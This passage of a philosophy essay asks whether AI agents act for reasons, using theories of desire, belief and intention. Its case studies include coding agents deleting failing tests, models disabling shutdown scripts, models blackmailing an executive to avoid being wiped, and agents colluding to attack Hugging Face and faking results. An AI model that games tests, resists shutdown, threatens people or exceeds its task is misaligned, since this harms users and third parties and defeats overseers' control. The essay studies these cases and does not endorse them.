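This argument works well for Smallville, where the surrounding program gives certain sentences the role of goals. It is less convincing for a coding agent, because its written instructions need not state what it is pursuing. Some agents in *ImpossibleBench* changed the tests despite instructions not to. If a coding agent has a desire in Fodor's sense, we should therefore look for it in the network's activations and in the weights that produce them. These aren't written in English, so we need an argument that they represent anything. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that the internal states of language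 models meet key conditions of several leading theories of representation. They treat robust dispositions to act as a further requirement for having beliefs, desires and intentions.

The standards also differ in how much they help with Davidson's question. An interpreter could make sense of the deletion by attributing either a desire for a good score or a desire to remove obsolete code, and both would have predicted it. The agent's dispositions can distinguish the two, since an agent that only wanted to remove obsolete code would leave a useful test alone even when it failed. But to say that the agent deleted the test *because* of one of these desires, we also need a state that caused the deletion. Representationalism therefore fits Davidson's causal claim best, although the state need not be a single pattern of activations. On List's account of control, the state could take many forms and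 still make the difference to what the agent does.

### How learning can make content matter

An inner state might cause a deletion even though what the state is about made no difference. Fred Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988) answers this worry by looking at how the state came to have its effects. On his account, a state's content explains behaviour if learning gave the state its influence over behaviour because of what the state indicates. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, states the conditions as follows:

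1. An internal state of the system is correlated with a feature of its environment.
2. The system learns to produce a certain output when it is in that state.
3. It learns this partly because the state is correlated with that feature.

Suppose a bird enters a certain visual state when it sees red pellets. It pecks at some, finds them tasty, and learns to peck whenever it is in that state. If the state had occurred just as often in front of red pebbles, pecking would have yielded food less often and the bird might never have formed the habit. So the state's correlation with pellets helps to explain why the state now causes pecking, and Dretske counts it as the bird's belief that a pellet is there. A thermostat also has a state that correlates with low temperatures and turns on the heating. But an engineer connected that state to the heating, so the thermostat has no belief on this account.

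Butlin thinks Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories by comparing its answers with the correct labels. Some of its internal patterns are presumably correlated with pictures of pandas, and because of that correlation it learned to answer "panda" when those patterns occur. It therefore meets the conditions, but it doesn't seem to pursue any goal.

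In reinforcement learning, a system's only feedback is a reward, and its outputs affect the situations it will face later. To do well, it has to learn to reach situations from which it can get more reward. AlexNet's feedback, by contrast, gives the correct answer, and its answer to one picture has no effect on which picture comes next. Butlin calls behaviour *instrumental* when a system produces it because it contributes to success over a whole episode. On his view, an agent must have learned its behaviour through a process that is sensitive to this contribution.

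Suppose a simple agent encounters a failing test. It can patch the program immediately for a reward of 0.3, or it can inspect the failure, which earns nothing but reveals the cause. Once it knows the cause, it can make a proper fix for a reward of 1. In *Q-learning*, a common method of reinforcement learning, the agent keeps an estimate, Q, of the total reward that will follow each action in each situation. After acting, it adjusts the estimate in the direction of this error:

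R + γQ(next) − Q(now)

R is the reward the agent just received, Q(now) is its estimate for the action it just took, and Q(next) is its estimate for the best action in the new situation. The discount factor γ, here 0.9, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose every estimate starts at 0 and moves by half the error each time, and the agent inspects and then fixes the failure on three occasions.

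| Occasion | Estimate for inspecting afterwards | Estimate for fixing afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.875 |

After the third occasion, the estimate for inspecting exceeds the 0.3 that an immediate patch would earn. Inspecting has never earned a reward itself, but its estimate has risen because it makes the rewarded fix possible.

This agent meets Dretske's conditions if it has an internal state that occurs when a test fails for an unknown reason. It learns to inspect when it is in that state, partly because the state is correlated with real failures. If the state had occurred at random, inspecting would have led to less reward. The agent also meets Butlin's further requirement, because it has learned to inspect for the sake of a later result.

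However, the agent does not yet have a separate desire and belief. Its estimate of 0.45 for inspecting combines what inspecting leads to with how rewarding that is, and the two can't be recovered from the number alone. Other systems store them separately. R-Max, an algorithm Butlin describes, has one table for what each action leads to and another for the reward in each situation. It calculates the total reward of possible sequences of actions and takes the first step of the best one. The first table determines what the system expects and the second what it seeks, which is close to Davidson's pair of belief and desire. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that systems which use a model to search ahead in this way are capable of something we may reasonably call action for reasons.

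This account applies less clearly to language models. Butlin argued in 2022 that a language model with only pretraining is not an agent, because its predictions in training never affect the text it sees next. But developers now also train coding agents by reinforcement learning on whole tasks, in which each command affects what the model reads afterwards. These agents seem to meet his requirement. Their weights stay fixed after training, but on his view an output is still an action if the right kind of learning produced the tendency behind it.

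Because of this emphasis on history, Butlin says that a system is not an agent if it has only learned to copy an agent's behaviour from correct examples. Developers often train small language models on the transcripts of larger ones. On this view, a small model that learned in this way to delete failing tests would have no goal in deleting them, even if it worked internally just like the model it copied. That seems wrong for predicting what the small model will do next, since both models would do the same. It is more plausible as an answer to Dretske's question about why the internal states have the effects they have.

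An agent's history also leaves open which goal it has, since models with different aims can earn the same rewards in training. Beliefs raise a similar problem. If failing tests always came with low scores in training, a state that indicated one also indicated the other, and Dretske's conditions don't determine which the state represents.

### A theorem about world models

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) address the question of belief by considering what an agent can do. They prove that any agent that can achieve a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. This world model approximates the probability that each action will move the environment from one state to another.

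The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose a test passes on some unknown fraction of its runs. We ask the agent either to write "low" and have at most *k* of the next 100 runs pass, or to write "high" and have more than *k* pass. A competent agent will choose the likelier alternative. If it writes "high" for every *k* up to 29 and "low" from 30 onwards, we can infer that the test passes about 30% of the time. The agent's choices depend on that probability, so the information must be in its policy (the rule that determines its next action from its goal and what has happened so far), and we can recover it without looking inside the agent or asking it for a probability.

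The accuracy of the model depends on how capable the agent is. If P is the true probability of some transition, the error in the estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Here *n* is the largest number of sub-goals the agent can handle in sequence. The failure rate δ measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible agent. If δ is 0.1, its chance of achieving any such goal is at least 90% of the best possible chance. With this δ, the error for a transition with a probability of 0.5 is at most 0.105 if *n* is 51 and 0.033 if *n* is 501. But for a transition with a probability of 0.01, an *n* of 51 allows an error of 0.021, twice the probability itself, so the agent need not have learned about rare events.

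The theorem does not apply to agents that aim only at the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can act optimally without its choices revealing anything about the transition probabilities. For other agents, they assume that the environment has finitely many states, that it works the same way over time, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. They also assume that the agent observes everything relevant and never chooses at random. A coding agent violates several of these assumptions. It sees only the files it opens, it usually selects its words partly at random, and if it deletes the only copy of a file, it may be unable to return to the earlier state.

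In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) removes the assumptions about observation and randomness. For agents that choose at random, the estimates are less accurate and the theorem requires a failure rate below one half. Cifuentes also shows that the agent needs to be good at far fewer goals than the original theorem assumed. Experiments by Richens and colleagues provide some support for relaxing the conditions as well. They trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them, but the method still recovered fairly accurate models from agents that did well on average.

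These results make it hard to deny that capable agents have something like beliefs by the dispositional standard. An agent that tends to choose actions that suit the true probabilities, whatever its goal, is disposed to act as if it believed them. The results do not establish belief in the representational sense. Richens and colleagues say the theorem shows that the agent's policy encodes a world model, but does not show that the agent uses the model for anything, such as planning.

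The theorem is also about accurate information, whereas explanations by reasons often depend on mistaken beliefs. If the agent deletes a test because it wrongly believes the test is obsolete, we can't learn what it believed from the true state of the project. Richens and colleagues show that their method would recover the agent's own model, including its errors, if we assume that the agent acts well by that model's standards. But this assumes, rather than proves, that the agent has a model.

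*Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) argues that the world models of the agents people actually use are implicit and fragmented, with parts spread across weights, prompts, stored documents, tools and the surrounding program. This makes it unclear whose belief a given piece of information is. A note in a stored file that a test is obsolete may count as a belief of the whole system even if the language model never reads it. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) extends the theoretical question to agents that have to work out from experience what sort of environment they are in, and asks what their memory must contain. A coding agent that starts on an unfamiliar project is in much the same position.

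An agent can have access to predictive information without using it well. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) gave agents a separate world model that they could consult before acting. Agents generally did worse when they were required to use it than when it was optional, and GPT-5 sometimes went a whole episode without consulting it, despite instructions to do so before every action. We therefore can't infer what an agent acted on from what it could have found out. Because the world model was an external tool, though, the results don't show that the agents ignored what they had learned themselves.

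### Evidence about goals

We can learn little about desires from the world-model theorem, because the researcher supplies the agent's goal. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for goals that language models already have. They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and asked them to choose one from each pair. The outcomes included the model receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property. For each model, they then tried to assign every outcome a *utility*, a number that measures how strongly the model favours it, so that the utilities would reproduce the model's choices.

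Since the choices vary from one occasion to the next, each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ². The probability that the model prefers *x* to *y* is

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the difference between the utilities into a probability. For example, if *x* is on average one unit better than *y* and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose *x* 84% of the time.

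The utilities fitted larger models better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*. Mazeika and colleagues could also use probes to predict utilities from the models' activations. When they asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the basic procedure with seven newer models. In four subject areas, the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices that were not used to fit them.

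These preferences are consistent enough to satisfy many interpretationists, but it is less certain that they are stable states that guide action. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question with the options in both orders and combined the answers. If a model always picked whichever option came first, the combined result would be 50% for each, the same as for a model with no preference. This is a sensible way to remove the effect of order, but an agent acts on one prompt at a time. A preference that appears only in the average may not explain what the agent did on a particular occasion, when the order of the options could have had more influence.

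Other researchers are more sceptical of what models say about their values. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, examined surveys meant to measure which culture's values a model shares. They tested whether the results reflect the model or the survey's design, whether a model that agrees with a culture on some issues also agrees on others, and whether prompts can reliably make a model represent a culture. They concluded that such surveys are unreliable. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) reports similar findings from earlier studies, in which the apparent consistency of a model's values depended strongly on how researchers elicited them.

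An agent with a stable goal may still act differently when the wording of its task changes, because the new wording can change what it believes about the task. This may be why GPT-5 cheated so much less once it had instructions to report flawed tests. The explanation is much less plausible when only the order of the options or the layout of a question changes, since neither gives the model relevant information. The best evidence of an unstable goal is therefore an agent acting differently after changes that should not affect its beliefs.

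Choices with consequences are also better evidence of a model's preferences than its answers about what it would prefer. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) asked models to choose actions whose outcomes were uncertain, and inferred from the choices how the models traded one kind of error against another. These inferred preferences described the models' later actions substantially better than their stated preferences did. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* likewise argues that there is a gap between the utilities models express and how they behave. On Davidson's account, the desire behind an action is the one that helped to cause it, so when a model's statements and choices conflict, its choices should usually count for more.

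A model's estimates of what *other* people want may be unstable too. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) had language models judge how much a person would pay for various items. If she would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, she should be indifferent between the first item and the second plus $10. The models' judgements did not fit such patterns, and no single set of utilities could faithfully summarise them. A coding agent could therefore have a steady desire to please its user and still act inconsistently, because its estimates of what would please her conflict.

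### The claim that machines cannot act for reasons

Some philosophers think that no evidence of this kind could show a machine acting for a reason. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) made this claim in arguing against autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*. They argued that even a weapon that chose its targets as well as a good soldier would be objectionable, because it would not act for the right reasons. They compared it to a sociopathic soldier, who may follow the rules but is not moved by the moral considerations behind them.

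Purves and colleagues intend their argument to work whichever theory of acting for a reason is correct. On Davidson's theory, acting for a reason requires a desire and a belief, and they hold that machines have neither. On other theories, it requires treating a consideration as counting in favour of the action, which takes some attitude towards that consideration. T. M. Scanlon thinks this is a belief-like attitude about what counts as a reason. Mark Schroeder thinks the consideration strikes the agent as salient, so that the agent finds itself thinking about it. Purves and colleagues deny that machines can have either attitude.

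They had narrow systems in mind, which might be very good at selecting targets but couldn't play chess, diagnose an illness or pass as human in conversation. It was reasonable to deny that such a system had beliefs about what counts as a reason. Current language models can discuss whether to delete an obsolete test and apply their conclusions in another project. Denying that these models have attitudes now requires a separate argument, although their breadth doesn't prove that they have them.

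That argument is hard to supply for desires and beliefs in general. Some present agents plausibly have them on the interpretationist standard and on dispositional accounts that don't mention experience. On the representational standard, whether they do depends on what researchers find inside the network. Denying that agents have desires or beliefs is easiest to defend if these require consciousness. On the *hedonic theory*, for example, to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be so, and an agent that felt nothing would desire nothing. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that we can conceive of someone who acts from duty and takes no pleasure in it. The hedonic theory would have to deny that this person wants to do her duty, which seems implausible.

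The alternative theories don't clearly exclude machines either. Sandis, in *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, asks whether robots can act in the light of considerations they take to favour their actions. On Scanlon's view, a coding agent would need a state that represents a test's being obsolete as a reason to delete it, and this state would have to guide the deletion. Writing "the test is obsolete, so I should delete it" is not enough, since the sentence might have no effect on what the agent does. But if the agent reliably kept tests whenever it came to represent them as current, and could explain why that mattered, it would be hard to say what it lacked other than consciousness. Schroeder's notion of salience is harder to apply. If it means only that a consideration attracts the agent's attention, Smallville's characters may already have something similar, since their program uses their goals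 in selecting which new observations get attention. If it means that the consideration *feels* important, the question is again whether the agent is conscious.

The sceptics could accept that machines can act for reasons and still keep much of their objection to autonomous weapons, because a machine might act for the wrong reasons. For example, a coding agent might leave a useful test alone only because deleting it would lower its score. It would be acting for a reason, but not because the user needs the test, and it might delete the test as soon as the scoring changed.

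## Finding the reason an AI agent acted on

At least three desires could explain why the agent deleted the test: to get a good score, to clear out obsolete code, or to give the user a clean run quickly. Davidson held that the reason someone acted on is the one that caused the action, so we have to find out which of these desires caused the deletion. This is easier with AI agents than with people in one respect, because researchers can put the same agent in the same situation a thousand times, change one detail, and see whether it acts differently. But it is hard to know which detail to change and what to conclude from the result.

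### Guaranteeing the outcome

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose a definition of intention. Roughly, an agent intends to bring about an outcome if some alternative to what it did would be just as good for it, provided the alternative were guaranteed to bring about the outcome too. For example, Alice waters her plants, which makes them grow. If they were sure to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them. So she waters them with the intention of making them grow.

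The definition also separates the effects an agent intends from side effects. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car, as he knew it would. He would not start the fire if he were sure to get the money anyway, but he would still start it if Alice's car were sure to burn anyway. He therefore intends to get the money but not to destroy the car. Lawyers sometimes say that people *indirectly* intend effects they were almost certain of, but this definition covers only direct intention. Similarly, a coding agent may have expected that deleting the test would mislead its user. If it would have deleted the test even if something else were sure to mislead her, then on this definition it did not intend to mislead her.

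An agent also intends the means to its ends. A robot that fetches coffee has to get the beans, work the machine and keep anyone from switching it off before it finishes. It intends each of these steps because it could skip any step that was sure to happen anyway. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent intends an outcome only if its decision can influence the outcome and the outcome can influence how well the agent does by its own standard.

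This makes Davidson's "because" testable. Suppose the man who exercises could be sure of losing weight without exercising. If he would then stay at home, he was exercising to lose weight. If he would still go, for the company, his wish to lose weight was a reason he had but perhaps not the one he acted on. The definition doesn't solve the problem of deviant causes, because it applies only to what an agent decides to do, and the climber never decided to let go. It does handle the case of the nephew who accidentally runs over his uncle, because he doesn't know that the pedestrian is his uncle and so doesn't see running him over as a way to bring about his uncle's death.

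### Several reasons at once

Sometimes no single reason is enough to make an agent act. In another of Ward and colleagues' examples, Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, and she would keep her money if giving achieved only one of these. The refined definition lets us guarantee several outcomes together. If guaranteeing a set of outcomes would make an alternative just as good as the action the agent chose, and guaranteeing only part of the set would not, the agent intends every outcome in the set. Alice also ends up on the charity's mailing list, but the set doesn't need to include that, so she doesn't intend it.

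To apply this to the deleted test with invented numbers, suppose a passing score is worth 1 to the agent and the effort of fixing the program is worth −0.1. Deleting the test takes no effort and is certain to produce a pass, so it is worth 1. Fixing the program has a 0.7 probability of producing a pass, so it is worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6.

| What we guarantee if the agent fixes the program | Value of fixing | Value of deleting |
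|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.6 | 1 |
| A shorter test file | 0.6 | 1 |
| No effort | 0.7 | 1 |
| A pass | 0.9 | 1 |
| A pass and no effort | 1 | 1 |

Fixing would be as good as deleting the test if it were guaranteed both to produce a pass and to take no effort. Neither guarantee is enough alone, so the agent intends both outcomes. The shorter test file is a side effect, because guaranteeing it too would make no difference.

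If a researcher guaranteed only the pass, the agent would still delete the test, and she might wrongly conclude that the score played no part in the deletion. To be sure, she would have to try combinations of outcomes, and ten outcomes have 1,023 combinations.

The answer also depends on which alternative we compare deleting the test with. Leaving the test to fail takes no effort and is worth 0, so it would need only a guaranteed pass to be as good as deleting the test. The wish for a pass therefore explains why the agent deleted the test instead of doing nothing. To explain why it deleted the test instead of fixing the program, we also need its wish to avoid effort.

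A last refinement excludes outcomes that would have happened anyway. In Ward and colleagues' example, a spy sends signals to lure enemy submarines into a minefield. If a signal fails to arrive and a submarine happens to choose the minefield, the spy did not intentionally cause this, because the submarine would have gone there whatever he did. Similarly, a fix would have produced a pass in 70% of cases, so when we compare deleting with fixing, the agent intentionally causes the pass only in the other 30%.

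### What the agent believes and what it does

Whether an alternative is as good for an agent depends on what the agent wants and what it thinks the alternative would lead to. Ward and colleagues therefore give a *subjective* version of their definition, which they apply to the agent's own picture of causes and effects. That picture is hard to examine in a real system, so they also give a *behavioural* version, in which researchers guarantee the outcome in the agent's actual surroundings. If the agent then acts differently, the researchers conclude that it intended the outcome, without needing to know its desires or beliefs beforehand.

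To apply this to the deleted test, researchers could have the scorer count the failing test as passed whatever the agent does, and also supply a ready-made fix. An agent that only wanted an easy pass would no longer need to delete the test, but one that wanted obsolete code gone would still delete it unless it learned that someone else was about to.

Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions agree under two conditions. The agent must be *robustly optimal*, meaning that it does what is best by its own standard whatever we change. It must also keep its original behaviour only when that is strictly better than the alternative. The second condition matters in the example because guaranteeing both a pass and no effort makes deleting the tests and the alternative equally good. An agent that still deleted the tests would then seem to intend neither outcome.

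The two versions can give different answers, as they do for Capraru's shopper. As he saw things, staying at home would have been just as good if someone had brought him the discounted avocados, so by the subjective version he went to get avocados. But if he would then have remembered the yogurt and gone anyway, the behavioural version implies that getting avocados was not his intention. The subjective version is right here, but it is harder to apply to a real agent.

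### A game player and a language model

Ward and colleagues apply the behavioural version to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to collect a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. One agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When researchers later put a coin directly in front of this agent, it still ran to the end, so getting the coin was not by itself enough of a reason for running there. Another agent trained on levels with coins in many places. This agent no longer headed for the end when a coin was in front of it, which suggests that it had been after the coin. Both agents would have looked equally good at collecting coins on the original levels.

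Ward and colleagues tested GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, by changing its prompt. In one test, a user who thought he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and GPT-4 told him to call for help. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 answered the question about aspirin. The researchers take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get him to seek medical help. In another test, GPT-4 had the goal of making the user say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user said "banana", but kept hinting when the user said "apple". When the instructions said that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", GPT-4 first tried to get the user to say "monkey", then "banana".

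These are demonstrations, not measured rates, which matters because language models usually generate text partly at random. If a model gave one kind of answer 60% of the time and another kind 40% of the time, with or without the guarantee, an answer with it and an answer without it would still differ in kind 48% of the time. A convincing test would compare many answers from each condition.

### Where the method goes wrong

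The behavioural version can mislead when an agent is far from optimal. Suppose a coding agent keeps deleting failing tests after we guarantee it a pass. It may be acting from habit, in which case past scoring is only an explanatory reason for the deletion. Or it may want the score and not realise that it no longer needs to delete anything. Its behaviour is the same either way. Ward and colleagues also acknowledge that the behavioural version may attribute intentions to anything that adapts. For example, a thermostat turns its heater off if another heater keeps the room at 20 degrees, so by this test it had intended to warm the room. They say the test suits a system better the more closely we can model it as a rational agent, and they think GPT-4 comes close enough because it adapts to its prompts across a wide range of tasks. That seems generous, because such models' choices can change with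 the order of the options.

Another problem is that an intervention that guarantees the outcome may also change what the agent believes or wants. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it and named the explosive. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him how to make it. Ward and colleagues suggest two other readings. GPT-4 may not have connected the French text with the explosive until the user named it, much as the nephew didn't connect the pedestrian with his uncle. Or it may have understood the text from the start and given more weight to avoiding harm once the prompt mentioned the explosive. It could have intended to teach him to make an explosive only in the second case.

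The method also fails when two goals call for the same behaviour in every case tested. In CoinRun's original levels, the coin was always at the end, so no experiment on those levels could have distinguished an agent that wanted the coin from one that wanted to reach the end. Nor can an experiment distinguish an agent that wants to finish its task from one that wants to stay switched on, as long as the task is unfinished.

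### Why some models resist shutdown

In 2025 Palisade Research reported in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* that some models sabotaged a mechanism for shutting them down. The models had to solve a series of simple maths problems, running a command to get each new one. Partway through, a message warned them that requesting the next problem would shut down their machine. Some then disabled the shutdown script and carried on. Schlatter and colleagues tested thirteen models in more than 100,000 trials for the published study, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026). According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the three most capable models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

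Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, argued in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* that unclear instructions explain this behaviour more simply than a desire to survive does. They argued that the user had asked for the maths problems to be solved, and the models did not know whether finishing them mattered more than allowing the shutdown. They built a similar environment and ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in it 1,000 times under each of several conditions. They counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately made the request that would shut it down.

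| Condition | Compliant runs |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to comply with any shutdown message | 84% |
| Instruction that complying takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace this one after a wipe | 100% |
| Original instructions, with the shutdown request only after the task is finished | 100% |

In many of the other 93% of runs, the model tried to submit the answers early, saved them, or read the relevant files, so the 7% does not mean that it sabotaged the shutdown in all the rest. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also each complied in all 500 runs when the instructions were clear, and again when the request came after the task.

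The last condition in the table comes closest to what Ward and colleagues' definition requires. Once the answers are in, finishing the task no longer depends on avoiding shutdown. If the models had mainly been trying to survive, they should have gone on resisting, but they did not. This is good evidence that they resisted to finish the task. Schlatter and colleagues also describe the models as subverting the shutdown mechanism to complete the task.

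The effect of the clearer instructions is harder to interpret. They told the models more about what the user wanted, without guaranteeing them anything. Given this information, a model with no interest in survival would comply, but so would a model with a mild preference for survival that cared more about following instructions. Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept that such a preference is possible and conclude only that this environment provides little evidence of one. The models may also have doubted that the threat was real. In 33% of the non-compliant runs without an instruction about shutdown, Gemini's chain of thought raised the possibility that the message was part of the challenge. When the instructions told Gemini to comply, fewer runs were non-compliant, but its chain of thought raised this possibility in 89% of them.

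Palisade had less success with clearer wording. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* tested increasingly firm instructions, the firmest of which gave allowing shutdown priority over every other instruction. These instructions reduced resistance, but OpenAI's models often still resisted. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's wording in their own environment, it worked less well than theirs. Schlatter and colleagues also found that models were less likely to obey an instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where developers usually put standing instructions. If the models had only been unsure what took priority, putting the instruction there should, if anything, have made them more likely to obey. So unclear instructions probably don't explain all of the resistance, although this result doesn't suggest a desire to survive either.

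One reader of *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* objected that "ambiguity" was the wrong explanation. He thought the models had realised that staying on would help them with their task, but gave this less weight than an explicit order. Someone replied that the models had reasoned this way about the task, but that the results were not evidence of a general tendency to preserve themselves. These explanations are compatible. The unfinished task explains why the models had a reason to avoid shutdown, and the unclear instructions explain why they acted on it. By Ward and colleagues' definition, the models did intend to avoid shutdown, as the coffee robot does.

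The two sides still disagree about whether it matters that the models intended to resist shutdown only as a means. According to the reply, if models take their goals from their instructions, developers can add an instruction that overrides everything else. The objector answered that staying on helps with almost any goal, so agents will keep finding reasons to avoid shutdown, and developers cannot list every such case in advance. Schlatter and colleagues' experiments do not settle this. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* points out that resisting shutdown in these experiments did no significant harm, and that most of the results from twelve of the thirteen models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

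### Whether self-preservation leads to blackmail

Some models have stated a wish to survive as their reason for acting. In a scenario designed by researchers at Anthropic, an AI assistant reads a company's email and learns that an executive is having an affair and is about to wipe the assistant. Some models write in their chains of thought that their survival comes before other ethical considerations, then threaten to expose the affair.

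Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, tested whether such statements make a difference. They took four models whose chains of thought they could read and edit, and collected 20 chains from each that ended in blackmail. They then went through each chain as follows:

1. Cut the chain just before a sentence, and have the model continue from there 100 times.
2. Keep the continuations in which the new sentence has a different meaning from the original.
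3. If the original thought comes back later in the chain, cut there and continue again, until the thought stays out.
4. Compare what the model finally does with and without the thought, using six categories that range from accepting the wipe to explicit blackmail.

Statements about self-preservation were the easiest to remove, and stayed out after about one to four attempts. Removing them had almost no effect on the final outcomes. Macar and colleagues measured the change in outcomes with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are the same. For self-preservation it was about 0.001 to 0.003. If blackmail and no blackmail were the only outcomes, this would be like the rate of blackmail falling from 50% to between 46% and 48%. Sentences that set out a plan, such as emailing the executive about the affair, had a larger effect. Macar and colleagues suggest that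 the statements about self-preservation were rationalisations, and that the decision came from noticing that the affair was useful and forming a plan.

This is good evidence that *writing* about survival did little to produce the blackmail, but weaker evidence that a wish to survive did little. The emails about the wipe were still in the prompt, so a model could still have represented the threat in its activations without mentioning it. Macar and colleagues make a similar point, and call the result a null finding that does not settle the matter. They add that models often have to write their goals down when reasoning about complex situations, so the missing effect still counts somewhat against self-preservation. The effect of the planning sentences doesn't identify the goal either, because a model could plan to email the executive in order to survive, to protect the company, or for some other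 purpose.

Researchers could apply Ward and colleagues' definition in a more direct test by adding an email that cancels the wipe, so that the model survives whatever it does. If it still threatened the executive, survival alone would not have been its reason. Anthropic's researchers instead removed every conflict between the model's goals and the company's, leaving only the threat of replacement by a better system with the same goals. Most models still resorted to blackmail, so a conflict over goals was not necessary, and a wish to survive remains a possible explanation. But some models wrote that they did not trust the description of the new system, and others argued that replacing them would be bad for the company. The researchers suspected a combination of these factors.

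### What the agents that attacked Hugging Face were after

In July 2026 about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were taking a test of hacking skills, in which each agent had to exploit a particular weakness in a piece of software and bring back a secret string called a flag. OpenAI gave two staff from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research access to about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be to learn how the automated scorer worked, although an obvious explanation is that they wanted to steal the answers.

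The best evidence is that, days before the attack, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any of their tasks. This happened to be the kind of guarantee that Ward and colleagues' definition requires. The agents could get their flags without attacking Hugging Face but attacked it anyway, so getting the flags was not their reason. Many were also already convinced that their task could not be solved in the intended way, so they had little use for legitimate solutions.

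The agents' messages and chains of thought show the missing motive. After reading a paper about the test, the agents believed that the scorer would check the record of each run and fail any agent that had obtained its flag improperly. They hoped that records of other runs, stored at Hugging Face, would show them how the scorer judged such cases. OpenAI was not using such a check, and the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags. Like Sam with his glass of petrol, they acted on a consideration that was false.

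The agents did not all have the same motive. One that coordinated much of the cheating also hoped to find a link between Hugging Face's systems and the software in its task. It appeared to lose interest when other agents found no such link, as we would expect if that had been its aim, but its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of budget. Other agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group and were generally inclined to help their peers. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which is hard to explain by a desire to raise their own scores. But another agent dropped a similar experiment because it put the risk to its own task at more than 10% and thought there was little to gain.

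METR lists several limits to this evidence. The transcripts were too long for people to read in full, so the investigators relied on AI agents to analyse them. These agents made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were studying. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5% of the attackers. The records covered just over 90% of the activity of the agents being studied on their main message board. About 7% of the transcripts contained results that agents had faked, though the fakes METR found were small and obvious.

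The investigation also did not cover how training had led the agents to behave this way. One researcher noted that they had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which could help explain why so many joined in, even if they did not consider that training at the time. METR could not test its explanation by experiment either, because OpenAI had made the research model behind about 95% of the attackers unavailable. The investigators therefore could not run the model again, tell it truthfully that nobody would check how it got its flag, and see whether it still attacked Hugging Face.

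## Whether deliberation changes what an AI agent does

Knowing which goal led an agent to delete a test does not tell us whether it mattered that the agent thought first. An agent that wanted a good score may have considered whether the user still needed the test and decided to delete it anyway. Or it may have been going to delete the test whatever it thought about. People who doubt that deliberation matters could be making any of three claims:

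1. *The written chain of thought is idle.* The agent would do the same thing if the text were different or missing.
2. *All deliberation is idle.* This includes any weighing of considerations that goes on in the agent's activations without appearing in text.
3. *Deliberation selects means but never alters goals.* It can change how the agent pursues what it wants, but not what it wants.

Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others. If an agent weighs reasons in its activations, its deliberation could affect what it does even if the text it writes does not. And even if deliberation only selects the means to an agent's goals, it can still determine whether the agent keeps a test, as it did when the coding agent considered how the user would read its report.

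### How much of a goal's effect passes through deliberation

Statisticians call a factor that passes on the effect of another a *mediator*. To find out how much deliberation mediates a goal's effect, we have to ask what the agent would do if it had the goal but deliberated as though it did not. The rates in this example are invented.

| Does the agent have the scoring goal? | How does it deliberate? | How often does it delete the test? |
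|---|---|---|
| Yes | As it would with the goal | 70% |
| Yes | As it would without the goal | 50% |
| No | As it would without the goal | 10% |

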